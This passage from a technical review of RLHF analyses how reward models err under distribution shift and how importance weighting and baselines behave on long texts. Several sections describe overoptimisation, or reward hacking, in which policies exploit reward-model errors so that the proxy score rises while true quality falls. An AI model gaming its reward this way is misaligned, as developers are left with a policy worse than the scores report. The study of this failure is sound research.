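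Whatever the cause of the error, a large shift can magnify it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on the error in a policy's predicted value. When the contexts have the same distribution in both settings, it reads

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\hat q-q\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[(\hat q-q)^2\big]}.$$

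The second factor is the model's root mean squared error on the logged data. For the model that is right on A and B but predicts 0.5 for C, this factor is 0.04 and the first is 6.04, so the bound is 0.242. The actual error in the policy's value is 0.24. The bound is nearly exact because the model is wrong only on the one prompt with a large weight.

### A better fit can give a worse policy

The unweighted line in the table has one fifteenth of the weighted line's squared error on the log, yet it pushes the policy away from the best prompt. More generally, London, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* that a model of limited flexibility can improve its predictions for actions that the new policy will rarely take while making them worse for actions that it will take often. The error on the log then falls while the policy gets worse. On four public datasets, they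 compared tree ensembles trained to predict rewards with ensembles trained to maximise an importance-weighted estimate of the policy's reward. Maximising the estimate gave the better policy on three of the four.

A reward model for text can also produce a worse policy after its measured accuracy improves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better. A larger model, Gold, had learned from Reddit votes and supplied the reference verdicts. They saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a story-writing policy. The version that agreed with Gold on 79.2 per cent of human-written pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent.

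They also compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often at every model size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak Gold rating. This result depends on Gold, which was itself an answer-only model trained solely on human-written stories. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare outputs from two of the settings, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, a sample too small to show which side was better.

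### How training finds overestimates

So far the target policy has been fixed. In training, the policy moves towards text that the reward model scores highly, and a score can be high because the text is good or because the reward model has overrated it.

Suppose the true click rates of the film service's 1,000 prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model's errors average zero, have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to the true rates. The prompt with the highest prediction then has, on average, a predicted rate of 0.73 and a true rate of 0.61. About half of its predicted gain over the average prompt is error, even though the model is unbiased across all the prompts.

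The same effect appears gradually during training. Let the policy be $\pi_\lambda(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda\hat q(a)}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation against the reward model. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[q]=\text{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(q,\hat q),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat q-q]=\text{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat q-q,\,\hat q).$$

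Training raises the average true reward as long as predicted and true rewards are positively correlated among the texts that the current policy produces, and lowers it when the correlation is negative. If the prediction errors are uncorrelated with true reward, their covariance with the predicted reward equals their variance, so the average overestimate keeps growing until all the texts the policy produces have the same error.

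Selection does not inflate every kind of prediction. If the analyst in the example moved each prediction halfway back towards 0.5, the top prediction would be 0.61 on average, which equals its average true reward. A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the general result that when each prediction equals the expected reward given the data, the average prediction under any policy chosen from those data equals that policy's average true reward. This requires correct assumptions about how rewards vary, which a misspecified model lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the problem as decision-making under misspecification, and lists repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text among its symptoms.

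### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers call the result overoptimisation or reward hacking: the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The standard experiment dates from work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against these proxies. They measured how far each policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original,

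$$K=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0}\Big],$$

which is 2.3 in the three-prompt example. As Aouad and colleagues recount, the gold reward at first rose roughly as $\sqrt K$ and later declined.

Aouad and colleagues ask how the amount of preference data affects this curve. In their model, true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no policy can gain more than

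$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. Beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, moving further only adds room for error. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gain that a policy reached followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely as $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000. Shortage of data is therefore curable but expensive. With $p=1$, that 500-fold increase raises the limit by only 37 per cent.

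The pattern persists in recent work with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run that scored answers to medical questions against checklists of criteria. On a separate benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the Gold Elo rating of one policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by the end of training.

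But a reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and compared it with the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small model wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy, which is harmless if the error is the same for every answer to a question. The judge also scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 96 per cent of the time. However, the run was short and used questions with definite answers, which leave a judge less room for systematic error than stories or summaries do.

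### Refitting the reward model with importance weights

If overoptimisation comes from fitting a misspecified reward model to the wrong distribution of responses, refitting it with importance weights should help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The method reweights the reward model's training loss, not the policy gradient, and needs no new labels.

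Let $y_w$ be the response that annotators preferred in a pair written by the original model $\pi_0$, and $y_l$ the other. The usual fit chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average of

$$\ell_\phi(x,y_w,y_l)=\log\Big(1+e^{\hat q_\phi(x,y_l)-\hat q_\phi(x,y_w)}\Big).$$

Let $L_\pi(\phi)$ be the reward model's expected loss on pairs from policy $\pi$. As the data grows, the usual fit converges to the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_0}$, but the best fit for the current policy is $\phi^*$, which minimises $L_{\pi_\theta}$. By definition $L_{\pi_\theta}(\phi^\circ)\ge L_{\pi_\theta}(\phi^*)$, and the inequality is generally strict after the first policy update. The reward model is then inconsistent for the current policy, meaning that no amount of data makes it converge to the best fit, and the gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too. This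 argument requires the reward model to be misspecified, which Ackermann and colleagues assume for human preferences. If some $\phi$ reproduced the preferences exactly, it would minimise both losses and the two sides of the inequality would be equal.

To estimate $L_{\pi_\theta}$ from the old pairs, they multiply each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

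The annotators' preference probabilities cancel, because they depend only on the texts. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the parameters that minimise the weighted average over $N$ pairs. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_{\pi_\theta}(\tilde\phi)-L_{\pi_\theta}(\phi^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak R_N+WC\sqrt{\frac2N\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how easily the model can fit random labels, and for suitably limited models it shrinks as $N$ grows. The correction thus removes the inconsistency, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight. To keep the last term constant, the number of pairs must grow with the square of $W$. In the film example, a pair of B and C has a weight of $2.22\times60\approx133$, which requires nearly 18,000 times as many comparisons as a weight of 1.

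Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues alternate between training with PPO on 100,000 samples and refitting the reward model with weights for the current policy. At each refit they also reset the optimiser and PPO's value function (its running estimate of expected reward). The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to the policy at the most recent refit, instead of close to $\pi_0$ as in ordinary PPO.

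The main test used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. An eight-billion-parameter gold model replaced the annotators, labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the final summaries against the references. With Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, three runs of each method gave these average win rates:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% |
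| DPO | 43.7% |
| PPO | 62.9% |
| Corrected, two stages | 71.4% |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6% |

The standard deviations for PPO and the corrected versions were between 1.7 and 2.9 points. Three corrected stages also did better in single runs with larger models. At 6.9 billion parameters, for example, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent. On a chatbot task the advantage was only about three points. When a commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and the final verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

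### Did the weights cause the improvement?

The complete procedure clearly beats ordinary PPO in these tests, but the weights can hardly be the reason. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced $w$ in all their language-model experiments with

$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{P_\theta}{0.9\,P_0+0.1\,P_\theta}\right)^{0.001},$$

apart from a few runs that varied these settings. Here $P_\theta$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities of the pair under the current and the original policy. The exponent alone turns a log-ratio of 100, an astronomically large weight, into a factor of about 1.1. The mixture in the denominator also keeps the fraction below 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. At the other extreme, a pair with a log-ratio of −100 still counts about 0.9. The weighted loss is therefore almost the same as the unweighted one.

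Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. But an exact geometric mean would have an exponent of about 0.009 for one response, or 0.005 for a pair.

Stronger weights made no consistent difference to the win rate. In single runs without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 turns a log-ratio of 100 into a factor of 20, so these runs covered both negligible and substantial weighting.

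Another set of single runs changed one part of the procedure at a time. PPO reached 59.6 per cent, and resetting the value function and optimiser brought it to 60.0. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5 per cent, against 68.6 for the full two-stage method. Nearly nine tenths of the two-stage improvement over PPO therefore came without changing the reward model, and the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Three stages reached 71.7 per cent, 4.2 points above the run that kept the first reward model. Refitting might account for some of this gap even without importance weights, because a newly trained reward model makes different random errors, and a policy that has exploited the old model's errors loses that advantage. No reported run refits the reward model without weights, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of refitting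 from that of the weights.

The best evidence that the weights help comes from a toy problem in the same paper. The action is a point in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. With undamped weights, the refitted model ranked the current policy's actions more accurately, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages while ordinary PPO stagnated. This supports the theory for a badly misspecified model and a two-dimensional action, but importance weights are much harder to use on a response of a hundred tokens.

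### Keeping the policy near the data

The usual guard against overoptimisation is a KL penalty. The optimiser maximises $\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\hat q]-\beta K$, and the solution is the policy $\pi_\lambda$ above with $\lambda=1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the data.

An inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof shows how limiting a policy's divergence from $\pi_0$ limits the reward model's average error. If the model's errors under $\pi_0$ are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average error is at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ for any policy within divergence $K$. This guarantee fails when rare texts have unusually large errors. For example, the errors of the model that misjudges only C have standard deviation 0.04 on the log, and the target policy's divergence is 2.3, so the formula gives a maximum average error of about 0.09, but the actual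 average error is 0.24.

The penalty also does not help with actions that the model underrates. With predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the penalised policy avoids a disaster, but it uses C, the best prompt, in only 0.9 per cent of cases, slightly less than the logging policy did.

A strong KL penalty can do more harm than good. Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, which plays the same role in an online form of DPO, and the peak Gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta=0.1$ to 1122 at $\beta=0.002$. Ackermann and colleagues' gains from moving the KL reference are consistent with this result, since each move lets the policy go further from the original data. They found that just lowering $\beta$ in PPO also helped, but less than their full method.

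Developers estimate the divergence from sampled log-ratios and often clip extreme values. Tang and colleagues point out that clipping reduces noise but creates a mismatch between the intended and the actual penalty, and that more samples do not remove this mismatch.

### Pessimistic predictions

Pessimism lowers the predicted reward of each action in line with the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose the film service has 900 rows with A, 90 with B and 10 with C, and a fourth prompt, D, that happened to be clicked both times it was shown. The observed click rates are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so a policy trained on them would favour D. A cautious standard error for a click rate from $m$ rows is $0.5/\sqrt m$. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.47 for A, 0.49 for B, 0.58 for C and 0.29 for D. C now ranks first because its advantage over A and B is large enough to hold up with ten rows, while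 D has too few rows to support its perfect rate. Unlike a KL penalty, this adjustment lets the policy favour a rare action if the log contains good evidence for it.

According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons in the ordinary way can fail where one trained on a pessimistic fit succeeds, if the data cover the right responses. Developers often measure the uncertainty of neural reward models by training several and checking how much they disagree. Aouad and colleagues include such ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimisation.

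Pessimism protects against lack of data much better than against misspecification. In the superlatives example, the standard errors of the fitted line shrink to zero as the log grows, but its prediction for C remains 0.43 too low. Ensemble members with the same structure, fitted to the same log, would all converge on that line, and their agreement would make the wrong prediction look certain.

### New responses and fresh labels

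Developers can always sample text from the current policy and, if they have no ratings for it, invent labels. Reward Learning on Policy samples several replies to a request, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a reply from the largest group as better than one from outside it. This works if the policy's most common answer is usually good, but once the policy has started to exploit the reward model, its most common answers may be replies that exploit it. Ackermann and colleagues' implementation of this method averaged 57.1 per cent in their TL;DR comparison, below PPO, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

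Another way is to train the reward model to represent old and new text similarly. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labelled text while also reducing the distance between its internal representations of labelled and unlabelled text, which a second component measures. They prove that, if the reward model's scores change smoothly, its error on new text is at most its error on labelled text plus a multiple of this distance. When they transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent.

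In a harder transfer, from short arguments to long student essays, the method raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, but a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86. Wu and Choudhury tested changes in language or task, but not in policy. If the policy is exploiting the reward model, the method could do harm, because the features that distinguish the new text may be the ones that make that text worse.

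Fresh labels address both misspecification and lack of data, since they show how people respond to the texts that the current policy writes. If the film service showed C to 100 visitors, it could estimate C's click rate with a standard error of 0.03, small enough to rule out a prediction of 0.5. A reward model that is too simple would still need refitting with most of the weight on the new rows. Ackermann and colleagues mention this option but set it aside as costly and slow. The labels also go out of date as further training changes the policy.

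## When do importance weights fail on text?

Importance sampling uses only recorded rewards, so it avoids the errors of a bad reward model, but it can fail on text in other ways. The weights of long responses vary enormously, the log may lack texts that the target policy prefers, and the recorded probabilities may be wrong. A flexible policy can also score well on the weighted objective by memorising the log.

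### A product over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a response with $T$ tokens is a product of $T$ ratios:

$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Under full support, each ratio averages 1 under the logging policy, whatever the earlier tokens were, and so does the product. The mean square behaves differently. If each ratio has a mean square of $1+c$ regardless of the earlier tokens, then

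$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]=(1+c)^T.$$

Suppose that at every token the logging policy gives each of two words probability 0.5, while the target policy gives them probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The mean squared ratio of target to logging probability is $2(0.55^2+0.45^2)=1.01$ per token. Over 500 tokens the mean squared weight grows to $1.01^{500}\approx145$, so 1,000 logged responses give an estimate about as precise as seven samples drawn directly from the target policy. If the target probabilities are about 0.61 and 0.39, each token multiplies the mean squared weight by about 1.05, and over 500 tokens it reaches about $4\times10^{10}$.

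*VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth and calls plain importance sampling impractical for that reason. A policy that only picks prompts avoids this growth because its weight covers a single choice. If the film service had picked uniformly among its 1,000 prompts, no weight could exceed 1,000, however long the descriptions were.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured importance ratios on competition mathematics problems. Their model answers a problem, reads a critique and answers again, and they train it on the second answers to improve its first attempts. The logging policy is therefore the model given the critique, and the target policy is the same model without it. The log-ratio averaged only 0.129 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.55, but 142 per response. The two policies' probabilities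 for a typical response therefore differ by a factor of about $10^{62}$.

Importance weights vary much less when the model being trained is nearly the same as the one that wrote the responses. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on tasks from scientific software, reports effective sample sizes between 95 and 98 per cent. Even so, the reward collapsed in one run while the effective sample size stayed in that range.

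### How many responses are enough?

The mean squared weight can overstate the number of responses needed, because much of it may come from texts that even the target policy seldom writes. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive a different requirement from the KL divergence $K$ of the target policy from the logging policy. They show that the necessary sample size is roughly $e^K$ if the log-weights of the target policy's own responses lie close to their mean, which is $K$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a log of $n=e^{K+t}$ rows, their bound on the error of the estimated value is

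$$\mathbb E\,\big|\hat V_{\text{IS}}-V\big|\;\le\;e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\mathbb P_{\pi_\theta}\big(\log w>K+t/2\big)}.$$

With only $e^{K-t}$ rows, the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to be far below 1.

| Preference at each of 500 tokens | Mean squared weight | $K$ | $e^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 145 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 61 to 39 | $4\times10^{10}$ | 12.6 | 300,000 |

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^K$ never exceeds the mean squared weight and can be arbitrarily far below it. A sample of size $e^K$ is not always enough. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proves that the sample must be about as large as the mean squared weight, when that is finite, to give accurate estimates over one broad class of functions.

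The threshold $e^K$ is also imprecise. In the second row of the table, the log-weights of the target policy's responses have a standard deviation of about 5, so going one standard deviation either side of $K$ gives sample sizes from 2,000 to 40 million. In the three-prompt example, $K$ is 2.3, which puts the threshold at ten rows, but nine in ten logs of that size contain no C.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimates of a probability to converge. By this condition, the average weight converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a random draw from the target policy becomes negligible compared with $n$. The target policy picks C, which has a weight of 60, in 60 per cent of cases, so the log needs many times 60 rows.

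These results imply a limit on how far a policy can move from its log. A million responses are enough for a divergence of at most about $\log 10^6\approx14$, or 0.028 per token for a 500-token response. A preference of 61 to 39 at each token uses 0.025. Doubling the response length halves the divergence available per token. Estimating the gradient usually takes even more data.

### Why a failed estimate can look precise

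In the three-prompt example, 37 per cent of 100-row logs don't contain C. These logs have only small weights, so their estimates hardly vary. Their estimated gradient for C averages −0.13, and an analyst would compute a standard error of about 0.03 from the rows. The usual interval of two standard errors, about −0.19 to −0.07, is entirely negative, although the true gradient is 0.084. The estimator's real standard error over all logs of this size is 0.23.

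Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this danger is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, independent of the two policies, at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance. The sample needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily larger, so a small estimated variance does not show that the estimate has converged. Their bound on the first sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest, but the effect also appears in small problems. In one example, the logging policy tosses a fair coin 100 times and the target policy tosses a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, falsely suggesting that the estimate had converged.

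On long texts, nearly all the weights can be close to zero. With 500 tokens and a preference of 61 to 39, the median logged response has a weight of about three in a million, and the weights in a log of 1,000 responses typically average around 0.05 instead of 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated value of the policy cannot exceed that average, however good the policy is. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for estimators that use weights to correct a reward model. When the weights are near zero in most samples, the correction vanishes and the reward model's bias remains.

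Another experiment used importance sampling on human preferences between chatbot answers to estimate how often a model's answers beat those of its opponents. Across four settings, the average error was between 0.26 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard deviation over ten repetitions stayed below 0.01. The response probabilities were unavailable, so the weights were estimated with a classifier. It is therefore unclear how much of the error came from importance sampling itself and how much from inaccurate weights.

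The average weight provides some warning. In the logs without C, it is about 0.40 with an apparent standard error of 0.06, which is clearly inconsistent with 1. But the average weight is also an importance-sampling estimate, so it can be noisy. Across 1,000-row logs from the example, its standard error is 0.19, so it would often miss a gap covering 10 or 20 per cent of the target policy's choices.

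### Texts that the service could not have written

A language model that samples from its full softmax distribution can produce any text, but services often leave out unlikely tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. According to *FlashSampling* (2026), serving software such as vLLM applies top-k first and then top-p. Every token these rules remove has a logging probability of zero.

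The effect of truncation compounds over a long text. Suppose truncation removes 1 per cent of the model's probability at each token. If the same model samples without truncation, only $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7 per cent, of its 500-token responses avoid every removed token. None of the other 99.3 per cent appear in the log, though many may read much like the logged responses. Deterministic serving is the extreme case, because each request then has only one possible response.

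Let $\mathcal U(x)$ be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in context $x$. The derivation of the importance-sampling estimator still works for all other actions, so the bias of the gradient is the missing part of the sum:

$$\text{bias}(\hat g_{\text{IS}})=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\mathcal U(x)}\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

Adding a constant to every reward changes this bias, because the scores do not sum to zero over $\mathcal U(x)$ alone. If the film service never used C, subtracting 0.76 from every reward would change the expected gradient for C from −0.132 to +0.05, because the estimator would then treat C as if it earned 0.76 instead of 0. The new sign is correct, but only because 0.76 happens to be a better guess at C's reward than 0, since the log has no evidence about C.

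Sachdeva and colleagues turned the image collection CIFAR-10 into a bandit problem and set all logging probabilities below 1 per cent to zero, so that some actions were missing from the log. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 badly damaged policies trained with plain importance sampling, because the method in effect gives missing actions a reward of 0, which was now the best possible. In the worst case, even with an unlimited log, the loss in expected reward is the full range of rewards multiplied by the largest probability that any candidate policy assigns to missing actions. For long texts this probability can be close to 1.

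They compared three remedies:

- Forbidding the missing actions removes the bias, but it performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. It also requires the old policy's probabilities whenever the new policy runs.
- Filling the gaps with a reward model worked well when the model was good and got worse as they withheld input features from it.
- Limiting the target policy's share of missing actions performed well throughout and needs no reward model.

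The third remedy uses the fact that the expected average weight and the share of missing actions add up to 1. Keeping the average weight near 1 therefore keeps the share small, and in the optimisation this constraint amounts to subtracting a constant from every reward. But the number of rows needed for the guarantee grows with $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive logging probability. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, the bound requires about 1.8 million rows to measure the share to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. For whole responses, $p_{\min}$ is so small that the guarantee is useless. Kiyohara and colleagues relax the support condition itself and require only that the logging policy can produce similar sentences.

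### Wrong or missing logging probabilities

If an analyst uses $\hat\pi_0$ in place of the true logging probability $\pi_0$, the expected estimate becomes

$$\mathbb E[\hat g_{\text{IS}}]=\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\psi_\theta(x,a)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

If every logged probability is wrong by the same factor, the gradient is only rescaled. Errors that differ between actions can change its direction, as uneven errors in a reward model do. In the three-prompt example, A, B and C contribute −0.060, −0.072 and +0.216 to C's gradient, for a total of 0.084. If C's probability is logged as 0.02 instead of 0.01, an error of one percentage point, C's contribution is halved and the total becomes −0.024, which reverses the gradient's sign.

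Estimated probabilities are not always worse than true ones. If the analyst replaces each prompt's logging probability with its observed frequency, the weighted sum simplifies to

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\,\psi_\theta(a)\,\bar r_a,$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the observed click rate of prompt $a$. This is the table of averages from the earlier comparison, whose standard error was about a third of importance sampling's. The method needs many rows for each action and context, which a log of whole responses does not have, so an analyst must model the probabilities instead. Errors then multiply over the tokens. Independent errors of about 5 per cent per token distort the weight of a 500-token response by a typical factor of three, and an error of 1 per cent in the same direction at every token distorts it by a factor of 145.

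Developers can get the probabilities wrong even when they own the model, because many use one program to generate responses quickly and another to train, and the two give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that these probabilities agreed closely early in training but differed more as the policy became more deterministic. In *Advantage Matching* (2026), the average weight of whole responses drifted away from 1 when vLLM generated them. With correct probabilities, full support and enough samples, that average would stay near 1 however much the learned and sampling policies differed. The drift therefore suggests wrong probabilities, truncated sampling or too few samples for such variable weights, although the paper attributes it to a mismatch between the two policies.

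Truncation can also go undetected if the log records the wrong probabilities. In the example where truncation removes 1 per cent at each token, the service rescales the remaining probabilities, which makes each logged response 152 times as likely as it would be under the full model. If the log records the rescaled probabilities, an untruncated copy of the model gives every response a weight of 0.0066, a clear sign of missing support. If it records the full model's probabilities instead, every weight equals 1, and the missing support can't be detected from the weights.

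### Policies that memorise the log

Even with correct probabilities and full support, training can go wrong. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, study policies flexible enough to choose separately for every context in the log. Importance-weighted training maximises

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

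If no context appears twice, a sufficiently flexible policy can maximise each term of the importance-weighted estimate separately. It does this by giving the logged action probability 1 when the reward is positive and 0 when the reward is negative. The logging probability changes the size of the term but not the position of its maximum, so correct weights don't prevent this.

Suppose the film service can tell its visitors apart, but they all have the same tastes. The optimal policy under $\hat V$ takes each visitor who clicked and shows them the prompt they clicked. Its estimated click rate is, on average, $0.5+0.6+0.9=2.0$, or 200 per cent. Its true rate for those visitors is about 0.52, because most of them had seen A, whereas showing everyone C would give 0.9. The average weight here is at least as large as the estimated click rate, so an average far above 1 is a sign of memorising. Subtracting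 a constant between 0 and 1 from the rewards does not solve the problem, because the policy then learns to avoid C for any visitor who happened not to click on it, and so fits the noise in the clicks as well.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable if one policy is optimal for it whichever action the log happens to contain. The weighted objective is stable in a context only if exactly one action has a positive reward after any subtraction. With two actions, each logged with probability at least $\tau$, the expected loss on the logged contexts is at least

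$$\tau\,\mathbb E_x\big[p_u(x)\,\Delta_r(x)\big],$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that the objective is unstable and $\Delta_r$ is the gap between the two expected rewards. If the service chooses uniformly and all rewards are positive, the bound is half the gap, which is also the loss from choosing at random. More uniform logging, which usually lowers the variance of the weights, makes this bound worse. For a policy that copies the choice of the nearest logged context, they prove that the loss can persist with unlimited data and noiseless rewards.

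Regression does not have this instability, because the best prediction for each row is its reward, whichever action the service took. In experiments, large neural networks trained with regression did only slightly worse when they saw just one reward per context, while those trained with the unstable weighted objective did much worse. On CIFAR-10, adding 0.1 to every reward made the weighted objective unstable and subtracting 0.1 made it stable. The stable version did about as well as regression on one of two logs.

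Large language models meet one condition of this argument, since they can memorise text and a log seldom contains the same request twice. But the theory also assumes known logging probabilities, a minimum probability $\tau$ for every action, and training that reaches the exact optimum. For whole responses $\tau$ is practically zero, so the lower bound on the loss is close to zero. The guarantee for regression also becomes uninformative, because it contains a factor of $2/\sqrt\tau$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues only conjecture that similar lower bounds hold for neural networks in general, and they did not test language models. They also warn that weighted training may do better than regression when the model is misspecified or some actions lack support, and both are common with text.

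Training that stops early or penalises distance from the original model may never reach the objective's optimum. The type of reward also matters. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, so the objective is unstable by that definition, but memorising one correct solution instead of another does no harm if both earn the same reward. Memorisation is a greater risk when developers train many times on a small log with one response per request and noisy clicks as rewards.

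## How can the variance be cut, and at what cost in bias?

In the three-prompt example, nearly all of importance sampling's variance comes from the rare rows with prompt C, which have a weight of 60. An analyst without a reward model can adjust either the rewards in these rows or their weights. Subtracting a constant from every reward adds no bias, but shrinking the weights nearly always does.

### Subtracting a baseline

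With a baseline $b$, the importance-sampling estimator becomes

$$\hat g_b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\psi_\theta(x_i,a_i)\,(r_i-b).$$

Under full support, the subtracted term averages to $b\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w\psi_\theta]=b\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\psi_\theta]=0$, so any fixed $b$ leaves the estimate unbiased. Without a baseline, a clicked row with C adds $60\times0.4=24$ to the sum for C's logit, and an unclicked one adds nothing. With $b=0.76$, the target policy's true click rate, the two amounts are 5.8 and −18.2, and the second occurs in only one C row in ten. The variance per row is then

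$$0.016(0.318)+0.16(0.266)+5.76(0.110)-0.084^2\approx0.67,$$

where the brackets hold the mean squared difference between click and baseline for A, B and C. Without the baseline it was 5.28. For 1,000 rows, the standard error falls from 0.073 to 0.026, which puts the true gradient of 0.084 more than three standard errors above zero.

The policy's own click rate is not quite the best baseline. Because the expected gradient does not depend on $b$, minimising the variance means minimising $\mathbb E[w^2\lVert\psi_\theta\rVert^2(r-b)^2]$, a quadratic in $b$ with its minimum at

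$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\lVert\psi_\theta\rVert^2\,r\big]}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\lVert\psi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}.$$

*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) derived a variance-minimising baseline for recommender systems, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived one for language models. This baseline is a weighted average of the rewards, with the most weight on the rows that affect the estimate most. For C's logit, the formula gives a baseline of 0.89, almost C's own click rate, and a variance of 0.57. Summed over all three logits, the variance falls from 8.07 to 1.07 with a baseline of 0.76, and to 0.94 with the best constant.

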